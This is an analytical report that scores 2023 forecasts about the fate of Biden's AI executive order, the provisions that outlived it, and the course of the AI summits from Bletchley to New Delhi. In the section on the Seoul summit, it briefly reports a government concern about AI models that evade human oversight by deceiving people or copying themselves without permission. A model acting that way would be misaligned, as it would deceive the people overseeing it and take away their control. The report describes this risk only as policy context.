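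All three were right. By July 2024 Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it, and TIME judged none likely to become law soon. Congress had still not enacted a national AI standard in June 2026, according to RealClearMarkets' *A Safety Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026), an opinion piece that criticised the White House for regulating too much.

Congress's failure to write the reporting duty into law helps explain why the order ended so abruptly, since Trump could not have repealed a law with one signature. Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on the order in Biden's White House, told TIME before the election that a federal law "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy". By then it was too late to expect Congress to pass one before January.

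### Support at the top

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists was the most optimistic of Henshall's experts. He thought the order had a better chance than most of making an impact because it had "buy-in from the very top", meaning the offices of the president, the vice president and the chief of staff. He said that Trump's 2019 order, by contrast, had received little concerted support from senior officials, and that only the Department of Health and Human Services had brought its AI policy into line with it.

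Others doubted that agencies would do much better this time. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Common Dreams that agencies might "do the bare minimum" and leave the order toothless.

Kaushik was right on this question. At the end of 2024 the Biden administration reported that agencies had met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. The administration was assessing its own work, but outsiders gave similar accounts. O'Brien and Parvini wrote that the work was "largely done". The law firm Mintz (2025) counted more than 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and agency councils that the order had produced, and for that reason considered the repeal partly symbolic. These accounts also show that agencies put the order into practice, which confirms the 0 for mechanism, previously left open, for Steven Tiell, the Atlantic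 Council panellist who called the order "vaporware".

Kaushik's argument applied only as long as the same people were in charge. All three offices he named changed hands on the day the order ended.

### How the order ended

| Date | Days since signing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 0 | Biden signs the order |
| 2 December 2023 | 33 | Trump promises in Iowa to cancel it |
| 8 July 2024 | 252 | The Republican platform promises to repeal it |
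| 5 November 2024 | 372 | Trump wins the presidential election |
| 20 January 2025 | 448 | Trump takes office and revokes it |
| 23 January 2025 | 451 | Trump signs a replacement order |

Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, "When I'm reelected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order", and promised to do it "on day one". The rally was probably on Saturday, 2 December 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* gives only the day of the week, and Michigan Public's *Trump and DeSantis display different campaign styles in competing visits to Iowa* (2023) places him in the state on that date. He gave free speech as his reason, claiming that the Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor political speech. He also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

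Trump made the promise in 2023, so it falls within the period covered, and it was more exact than anything a commentator wrote. He specified who would act, how, on what day and under what condition, and all of it came true. He still should not be ranked against the commentators, because he was describing something he would control. His statement is better treated as evidence that they could have used, although most of them had published weeks before he made it.

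By the summer, the Republican platform promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Fortune (2024) noted that voters didn't yet regard AI as a top concern. Few voters were likely to object, so making and keeping the pledge carried little political risk.

Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office, along with many others. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* gives the total as 78 presidential orders and memoranda. The AI order is number 59 on the list in the Federal Register, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions relating to the West Bank.

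Later accounts disagree about which order revoked Executive Order 14110. It was Executive Order 14148. That number heads the official printed page in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and Trump gave the same number when he reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in March 2025, in a letter printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is the text of the replacement order of 23 January, number 14179, already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

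The White House probably caused some of the confusion about the date. Its fact sheet for the replacement order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists revoking Biden's order among the things that "today's executive order" does. Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*, an explainer on the technology site Built In, has a note dating the revocation to 23 January. The three-day error doesn't matter for a forecast about the end of 2025, but it would make a correct prediction of repeal on day one look wrong.

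The order lasted 448 days. Its first year had 366 days because 2024 was a leap year, and another 82 days passed between 30 October 2024 and the inauguration.

### What anyone could have known in 2023

When Biden signed the order, the election was a year away and close to even. Darrell West, writing for Brookings that week, said that many people at home and abroad expected a closely fought campaign. A Democratic president was very unlikely to cancel the order, so its chance of ending in January 2025 was roughly:

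P(revoked) = P(Republican wins) × P(revoked if a Republican wins)

If Trump had a 50% chance of winning the election, the chance that he would revoke the order once elected had a limited effect on the overall forecast. Someone who put that second figure at 70% in early November 2023 would have got 35% overall. If Trump's promise in Iowa then raised it to 95%, the overall figure would have risen to only 47.5%. Even certainty that he would revoke the order could not have lifted the overall figure above 50%. Trump's win then roughly doubled it.

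A commentator who wrote in 2023 that the order "will be revoked" would have been right, but would also have been claiming to know who would win the 2024 election. Writers who said only that a president could revoke it had a sound reason not to make a forecast, but they left out the size of the risk. A 35% to 47% chance that the whole order would be gone within fifteen months was large enough to affect how companies and agencies planned, and readers could not tell whether a phrase like "always vulnerable" meant 5% or 50%.

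In *One Year Into Biden's AI Order*, published six days before the election, Wang (2024) still treated the future of federal AI policy as depending on whether Trump or Kamala Harris won.

After the election, opinion converged quickly. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* includes twelve statements dated between 6 November 2024 and 14 January 2025. All twelve allowed for at least a partial rollback, and eight predicted that Trump would repeal the order itself. Hammond thought a repeal on day one was likely. Oliver Roberts predicted it would come in January 2025. The law firm Skadden was the most cautious, writing six days before the inauguration that Trump "may repeal some or all" of the order.

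The list has one clear dissent, from an unnamed person who could imagine the administration narrowing the order but had "a very hard time believing" that it could eliminate the order entirely. The page dates this remark to 27 January 2025, a week after the order was revoked. Another entry, dated mid-February, predicts a revocation "by February". The dates evidently don't always show when people made their predictions, so anyone who scores the list should check the original statements first.

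Forecasters in November 2024 were more accurate than commentators in 2023, but they did not necessarily understand executive orders better. They had seen the election result, Trump's public promise and his party's platform, so it took little skill to predict that he would keep a promise that had no downside for him.

### The reasons for revoking it, and the defenders' reply

The revoking order contains nothing specific about AI. In its opening section, the administration criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and presents the revocations as a return to common sense. It gave its reasons for ending the AI order three days later, when it issued the replacement.

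One reason was the burden on business. According to the fact sheet, Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development and would stifle private innovation and threaten America's technological lead. The other reason was values. The replacement order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which echoes Trump's complaint in Iowa about censorship.

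Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, had already told TIME in July 2024 that the order forced officials to create "new, complex burdens" for small businesses and innovators. He also said that over-regulation could hand America's lead to China.

This criticism exaggerated the order's direct effect on companies. The order's toughest requirement was a report, which only developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters had to file, so it didn't apply to small businesses. The criticism was more reasonable as a warning about where the order might lead, since Zvi, who was far more sympathetic, also read the order as a prelude to possible regulation. The complaint about social agendas also had some basis in the text, since equity and civil rights were among the order's eight guiding principles, although the duty to report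 on large models had nothing to do with them.

Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of Biden's science office, defended the order. She told O'Brien and Parvini that the review of past actions seemed "backward looking" because it threatened programmes "that are already helping people". She said Biden's policies had aimed to protect both innovation and the public. Fields-Meyer had made a narrower defence before the election, saying that every American should be worried if the Trump campaign considered national security safeguards to be radical liberal ideas.

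Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, had warned that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". Her warning is hard to reconcile with the evidence that agencies had finished most of their tasks. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, was more precise. She feared that a president would repeal the order before it could have a lasting impact, and she said so six months before the repeal.

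The two sides largely argued about different things. The administration objected to what the order might become, while the order's defenders praised what agencies had already done under it. Evidence from the first fifteen months could not settle the administration's objection, and because the order was then revoked, there would be no later evidence to settle it.

### Scoring the five claims

The table below treats each claim as a firm forecast and gives the original wording in the last column. A dash means a blank entry. Direction has two marks, one for the last day of 2024 and one for the last day of 2025.

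| Claim, read as a forecast | Direction (2024, 2025) | Mechanism | Timing | Extent | What people actually wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new president will cancel it | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | That a president could; only Brunner gave a date |
| Courts will strike at its use of the Defense Production Act | 0, 1 | 0 | – | 0 | Villasenor objected to the use; Blanchard thought a challenge unlikely |
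| It will grow into heavy regulation | 1, 0 | 0 | – | 0 | Thierer called this a risk |
| Congress will reinforce it | 1, 0 | 0 | – | – | Toner and Schumer said that Congress needed to act |
| Support at the top will get it carried out | 1, – | 1 | – | – | Kaushik gave it a better chance than most |

Three of the claims get different direction marks at the two dates because the order was still in force at the end of 2024. The claim about the courts gets 0 for extent because a ruling against the Defense Production Act provisions would have removed only the reporting duties, whereas Trump cancelled the whole order.

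Under the strict rule that statements about what "could" or "should" happen don't count as forecasts, the first four rows drop out and only Kaushik's remains. The other real forecasts were that companies were unlikely to sue (Blanchard) and that Congress was unlikely to legislate (Bradford, Thierer and MIT Technology Review). They did well, but each predicted that something would not happen, and such predictions are usually more likely to be right.

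Commentators who questioned whether the order would survive correctly named a new president as the threat. The coverage as a whole, though, focused more on other weaknesses. Henshall's article on the order's limits discusses legal authority, enforcement, the computing threshold and Congress. It mentions Trump as the author of a less successful AI order, but not that he or any other successor could cancel this one. Morrison Foerster's alert examines whether the president had the power to impose the reporting duties, but not whether the next president would keep them.

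Even the writers who correctly pointed to the order's legal form gave only part of the explanation. A president could revoke the order in a day, but that was equally true of orders that survived. Biden signed two more orders touching on AI in January 2025, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity, and Trump left both in place on his first day. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggests that the data-centre order may have survived because Trump wanted the AI industry to grow. Trump revoked the 2023 order because his party had come to see it as a burden on business and a threat to free speech, and had specifically promised to repeal it.

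A forecaster in November 2023 could have found both parts of that explanation, but usually in different places. Critics such as Thierer gave the motive but didn't mention revocation, which MIT Technology Review raised without saying why a president might do it. Wolfe came closest to connecting the two. Her newsletter says that a new president could invalidate the order and, in the next sentence, quotes Thierer's complaint about back-door regulation, but it doesn't suggest that the complaint might be the president's reason.

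## What outlived the executive order, and what came back

Trump's revocation of Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not cancel what agencies had made under it, since Section 2 of the revoking order, in the Federal Register, lists only presidential actions. The order's computing programme for researchers continued, although its toughest duty on companies ended.

### How many tasks agencies finished

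Within weeks of the signing, Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) split the order into 150 requirements. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 actions in the same text, presumably because it used larger units.

The Biden White House published its own tally, *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), on the order's first anniversary, 30 October 2024. It reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". In an anniversary panel from Brookings (2024), Courtney Radsch mistook these for the whole order and credited agencies with completing all 150 requirements. Some of those had deadlines in 2025, and others were open-ended.

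The share of the order's requirements completed by October 2024 can only be estimated. For the first 90 days, the White House listed 29 completed actions, which Stanford HAI matched to 31 of the order's 150 requirements. At that rate, 100 actions would cover about 107 requirements, or 71%. If the White House's count is accurate, the true figure was probably a little higher.

The Stanford researchers marked a requirement as implemented only when they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheets.

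| Point in time | Who counted | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Day 90, January 2024 | Stanford | 11 of the 21 requirements that were due and that the White House called complete (52%) |
| Day 180, April 2024 | Stanford | 49 of 69, on the same basis (71%) |
| 30 October 2024 | White House | Everything due, more than 100 actions |

Both Stanford results come from Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* and are lower limits, since an agency can finish a task without publishing proof. At day 90, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* also found eight requirements in progress, which left two of the 21 with no confirmed progress. It did not mark company reporting as complete, partly because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

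Stanford HAI last updated the statuses in its tracker on 18 June 2024, so the tracker has no count for October 2024 or January 2025. An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, supports the White House on a small part of the order. It found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI Agencies Implementing Management Requirements*.

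By the government's own count, again the best available, everything in the order had been completed by January 2025 except a few tasks due that year. One set of tasks was due 450 days after the order was signed, two days after it was revoked. The order also called for at least four new national AI research institutes by April 2025, and the White House had reported two by October 2024.

### Company reports on large training runs

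The Commerce Department started collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the models the order covered. The White House later confirmed that companies had reported their training plans, test results and large computing clusters.

In September 2024 the department proposed a regular reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report each quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions could stop only after filing seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. The proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes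 Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

The public could comment until 11 October, which left the department 101 days to finish the rule before the inauguration, and it did not finish. The department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at the "final rule stage", months after Trump had revoked the order behind it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). An agenda entry does not require companies to report anything, so a scorer should not count it as survival.

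The legal power to ask these questions survived. In its proposal, the Commerce Department relied on Defense Production Act authority that an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated to it. Biden's order instructed the department to use that authority for AI. Without that instruction, the department could still send another survey but no longer had to.

### The AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, two days after Biden signed the executive order. The institute was a way of carrying out the order, but the order did not create it. By October 2024 it had agreements with two leading developers and had begun testing their models before release. A national security memorandum that month gave it a formal charter and made it the centre of the government's testing of advanced models.

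In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its new mission stressed voluntary work with industry, national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more duties. One was to assess, with the Energy Department and the National Security Council, what foreign frontier AI projects mean for national security, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

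The institute stayed open and still evaluated models, so any 2023 prediction that it would close was wrong. A prediction that it would keep its original purpose was only partly right, because its name no longer included the word "safety" and the administration wanted it to help American companies compete as well as test their products.

### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

Cameron Kerry wrote in the Brookings anniversary panel that the order's most consequential product was perhaps the White House budget office's March 2024 guidance, known as M-24-10. It covered uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as screening job applicants or identifying criminal suspects. Agencies had to test these systems under realistic conditions. If a system affected rights, they also had to check whether it treated demographic groups differently and reduce any differences they found.

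Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had filed compliance plans or declared in writing whether they used AI. By comparison, only 12% of the agencies covered by Trump's 2019 order had published the plans it required. Of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for it. The main duties took effect on 1 December 2024, seven weeks before the revocation, so there was little time to see whether they worked.

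Trump's replacement order of 23 January 2025 instructed the budget office to revise the guidance, and in April the office issued a new memorandum, M-25-21. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to test risky systems, assess their impact and arrange human oversight. The memorandum merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI. It also dropped the explicit duty to reduce demographic disparities, which fits the administration's complaint about "engineered social agendas".

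Wang had partly anticipated this in October 2024. She thought a repeal might threaten the chief AI officer posts but noted that the budget office's guidance protected them separately. That guidance was also rescinded, but by then administrations of both parties wanted the posts.

### The research computing pilot

The National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. By October 2024 it had supported more than 150 teams in 34 states, on subjects from deepfake detection to medical diagnosis. The Trump administration kept the pilot and proposed in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) to use it to help make large-scale computing available to startups and academics.

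The pilot lasted partly because it offered free resources and placed no duty on companies, so it had users and few natural opponents. The idea also predated Biden's order, since Congress had commissioned plans for such a resource in a law passed during Trump's first term.

### The 10^26 threshold

The order's computing threshold was only a stopgap, yet it has spread further than almost anything else in the text.

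The Commerce Department reused the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful models. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, models above the threshold were exempt if their weights were openly available or if they were weaker than the best open models. The rule took effect a week before Biden left office. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

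A year later GAO decided that the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review new regulations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. In May 2026 the threshold was therefore still part of a federal regulation, but it was a clear case of non-implementation because the responsible department had declined to enforce it.

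California and New York put the executive order's computing threshold to more practical use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold.

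The number has stayed the same, but it covers more models as training runs get larger. It may not survive, however. In June 2026, Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### The five provisions side by side

In the table, "held" means a provision continued in much the same form, and "changed" means the same body now does a somewhat different job. "Replaced" means a new text covers the same subject, and "ended" means nothing covers it at any level of government.

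| Provision | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on large training runs | The duty lapsed with the order; the Commerce Department had not finished its rule | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed CAISI in June 2025, with more emphasis on national security and industry | Changed |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | New guidance in April 2025 kept the officers and much of the testing | Replaced |
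| Research computing pilot | Included in Trump's AI Action Plan | Held |
| 10^26 threshold | Now defines frontier models in California and New York law | Replaced |

Four of the five provisions have a successor of some kind, so the order looks much more durable than its 448 days suggest. The one that ended was the reporting duty, the only provision of the five that compelled AI developers to tell the federal government anything. If all five count equally, most of the order survived, but a scorer who cares mainly about oversight of powerful models will conclude that its most important part did not.

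Counting all 150 requirements would raise the score further without telling us much more, because a large share were one-off reports and guidelines.

### What the federal government did about frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) calls it the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing what such systems can do. It is the first of Trump's orders to do so, but the AI Safety Institute had been testing unreleased models since 2024.

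*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to those models.

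News reports often described this as a 30-day review before release, as *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) did. The order's wording is narrower. Access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together and that may get the model well before the public does. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

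Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but called it off, saying he disliked parts of it. He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and people in the technology industry. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft already excluded mandatory approval, so industry pressure in those last weeks cannot explain why the final order is voluntary.

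An official told the press in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders are therefore less able to check this order than Biden's, for which Stanford could verify half of the early claims. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

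| What the 2023 order did | Does the June 2026 order restore it? |
|---|---|
| Required companies to report training plans | No |
| Required them to share safety test results | No, but they may let the government examine a model |
| Required them to report who held model weights and how they protected them | No |
| Required owners to report large computing clusters | No |
| Had the government develop tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly: for cyber capabilities, but not biological, chemical or nuclear ones |
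| Set rules for agencies' own use of AI | No; the 2025 guidance does this |

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026). The closest equivalent in Biden's order was the White House AI Council, which coordinated the agencies' work. The task force could also coordinate, but announcing it did not restore any of the order's reporting duties.

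Congress had three larger proposals before it in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model's release. None would override stronger state laws, so all three would leave California's and New York's use of the threshold in place.

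All three bills would go well beyond the disclosure that Biden's order required, and as laws they would be harder to undo. But none had passed by 4 December 2026, and a scorer should give an unpassed bill no more credit than the 2023 statements that Congress "must" act.

### Did the commitment survive, or did a new policy replace it?

One can read these events as the old commitment returning under other names. Biden's order required companies to report tests of whether their models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and Trump's 2026 order is mainly about the same danger. Voluntary access before release was also how the AI Safety Institute worked in 2024. On this reading, any government that looks closely at powerful models will eventually want to test them, whatever it thinks of its predecessor.

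The other reading is that the administration made a new policy in response to new capabilities. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the June order as a sharp change of direction, which supports this reading over one in which the policy had continued all along. In the order, Trump takes credit for removing the previous administration's constraints and justifies the new measures by citing the security problems that advanced AI now creates. The design also differs, with a classified test of capabilities replacing the public computing threshold and the National Security Agency making the key decision. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a consulting role.

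A commitment survived, rather than came back, if someone kept carrying it out in the meantime. By that standard, the institute, the computing pilot and the chief AI officers survived, because they continued from one administration to the next. Federal oversight of frontier developers mostly did not. For the 498 days between the revocation and the June order, longer than Biden's order had been in force, no presidential order gave the government a role in assessing these developers' models. CAISI's voluntary work partly filled the gap, but nothing replaced the mandatory reports.

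The first reading therefore fits the institutions, and the second fits the June order better. A forecast that "the US government will test frontier models in 2026" can be scored as right even if a forecast that "Biden's reporting regime will last" is scored as wrong. Counting the June order as a continuation would credit people for predicting that a policy would last when it had ended, just because a later government faced a similar problem.

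### Who expected part of it to last

None of the four panellists who raised reversal in 2023 forecast which parts of the order would remain. Lloyd Whitman of the Atlantic Council panel came closest by warning about the actions that would give the order teeth. His warning fits the reporting rule, but it fits the institute and the computing pilot less well because both outlasted the order. Carole House's remark about the lasting influence of Biden's vision looks more accurate now than it did after the revocation, though it remains unscored.

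Clear statements about whether the order would last came a year later. The Brookings editors wrote in their introduction to the anniversary panel that the order's tenets "may outlive any possible repeal", because federal agencies were doing much of the work. In December 2024 Axios suggested that Trump's promised repeal could be "more of a rebrand", and named company reporting and government purchasing as the parts most open to change. Axios was right about both, since company reporting ended and the budget office rewrote the purchasing rules.

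By then most of the order's deadlines had passed, and it was clear which tasks agencies had finished and which still depended on a president's support. Telling them apart was harder in 2023, but the order's text already showed which tasks were one-off and which were continuing.

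## The Bletchley Declaration: what was predicted and what the summits became

Unlike Biden's order, which ended on a known day, the Bletchley Declaration has never ended. All 28 countries and the EU remain on the UK government's list of signatories, so a scorer has to check predictions about the declaration against what governments did afterwards. In the declaration, the governments promised to keep meeting and to study the risks of frontier AI together. Alongside it, they agreed to back a scientific report, and a smaller group planned government testing of new models.

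### What people expected in November 2023

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, was one of the more hopeful readers of the declaration. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he called it "an important step forward" and saw an international consensus that frontier AI carries significant risks. He also hoped that the next summit, in South Korea, would produce agreement on "international standards and monitoring". This hope is easier to score than his praise because it comes with a place and a date.

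Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, he said the outcomes felt "more like a step in the wrong direction". He argued that governments had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so ignored a decade of research on the harms AI was already doing. Later events can show whether the summits kept this narrow focus and whether governments went on avoiding what he called "hard regulation", but not whether the direction was wrong.

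In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, written for Fortune, Meyer (2023) found little "in the way of firm commitments" but thought it crucial that the summits would be regular. He expected one in Korea in six months and another in France in a year.

Two commentators flatly predicted that the declaration would achieve little. Keegan McBride, also at Oxford, wrote that its impact was "unlikely to amount to much". Martha Bennett of the advisory firm Forrester told The Next Web (2023) that the declaration would have no real impact on how countries regulate AI. She added that the countries would not have agreed to the text if it had contained any meaningful detail on regulation.

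In the subtitle of *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray (2023) asked whether rivals could keep cooperating, but they didn't answer the question. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, thought that bringing China into the discussion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement. We can test whether the cooperation lasted by checking whether the United States and China both signed the texts of later summits.

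Some commentators also feared that large companies would set the agenda. Lewis Liu, who ran a machine-learning startup, told The Next Web that startups expected big technology companies to use the forum to "regulate away open-source AI systems". Felipe Thomaz, an Oxford marketing professor, believed that the lobbying had already worked and that companies now needed government approval to release a product. Neither the declaration nor Biden's order required such approval. Liu's fear can be checked as a prediction that the summits would lead to restrictions on open models.

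In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey feared that AI would "have already moved on" by the time the new safety institutes knew how to operate.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley, made the most detailed prediction of what would happen to the summits. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he named three disputes that "will feature in future summitry". They were over what the dangers were, whether governments outside the rich West, such as those of India, Brazil and Nigeria, should have a greater say, and whether regulation would protect the existing technology giants.

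None of these people raised the possibility that the United States, or the UK itself, would refuse to sign a later text.

### Four summits and a fifth on the calendar

| Summit | Stated aim | Who signed | Who did not | "Safety" in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Understand and address the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | – | 12 |
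| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China (both texts); Brazil and Ireland (ministers' text) | 8 (leaders), 20 (ministers) |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Advance the public interest and narrow digital divides | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US, UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | 4 |
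| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Share the benefits of AI with all humanity | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria, Türkiye | 0 |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | – | – | – |

The fourth column lists only countries that had backed the Bletchley Declaration. The last column shows how often the word appears in the body of each text, excluding headings.

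Meyer was right that the summits would continue. Seoul came on time, but Paris came in February 2025, about three months later than he and the British government had expected. The gaps between summits have grown from about seven months to nine, then twelve, and sixteen before Geneva. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (January 2025), Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote that an interval of six to nine months might suit the pace of AI progress, but they doubted that senior politicians could keep it up. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), Velasco, Martinet and colleagues called the series "improvised" and asked for a formal structure.

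Switzerland, the next host, has at least fixed a date well ahead, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported in July. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the Swiss government expects to spend about six million francs and has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. Its two priorities are AI as a source of innovation and prosperity, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. The second priority is close to the subject of Bletchley, so safety may get more attention in Geneva than it did in New Delhi.

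#### Seoul: more topics, and more on risk

The Seoul summit produced three documents, none of which China signed. Leaders signed a declaration and an annex on safety science, and a larger group of ministers signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three.

Dennis and colleagues treat China's absence from the leaders' declaration as a sign of how hard it was to keep the country committed. But the ten countries and the EU behind that declaration are the same group that backed the 2023 chair's statement on testing, which China had not joined either. The ministers' statement is a better comparison with the Bletchley Declaration, because 25 of the 27 countries that backed it had also backed Bletchley. China's absence from the ministers' statement therefore shows a real loss of support,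 though people usually cite the leaders' declaration as evidence of it.

The Seoul summit went further than Bletchley on substance. Ministers described two kinds of severe risk: models that help people outside government build chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In their annex, leaders said they intended to promote international standards and listed monitoring AI incidents as a possible step.

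That is about half of what Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped for. Governments agreed they wanted standards and monitoring but adopted neither, and one of the two leading AI powers did not join the agreement.

#### Paris: the US and the UK refuse

The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, including access to AI, jobs, energy use and international governance. Safety appears only as one of several adjectives in the second priority and in a short paragraph further down. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The statement omits the risk thresholds that ministers had wanted ready by then.

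China signed. Business Standard reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The British and American governments refused for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Washington gave no comparable account of its objections to the text, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Vance thought governments were already too worried about serious risk, while Britain objected partly because the text had too little about it, so it would be wrong to record the British refusal as "rejected AI safety".

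#### New Delhi: everyone signs, and the subject is gone

A year later both governments signed the New Delhi Declaration, and so did China. It was the first summit text since Bletchley that the United States and China had both signed.

More signatories joined after the summit. Fortune (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations on 23 February, and the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) lists 89 countries and the EU. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries and two organisations, and includes Russia and Iran. Resolution criteria based on the number of signatories should therefore specify which date and list to use.

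The text contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety" or "risk". The closest it comes to either subject is a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".
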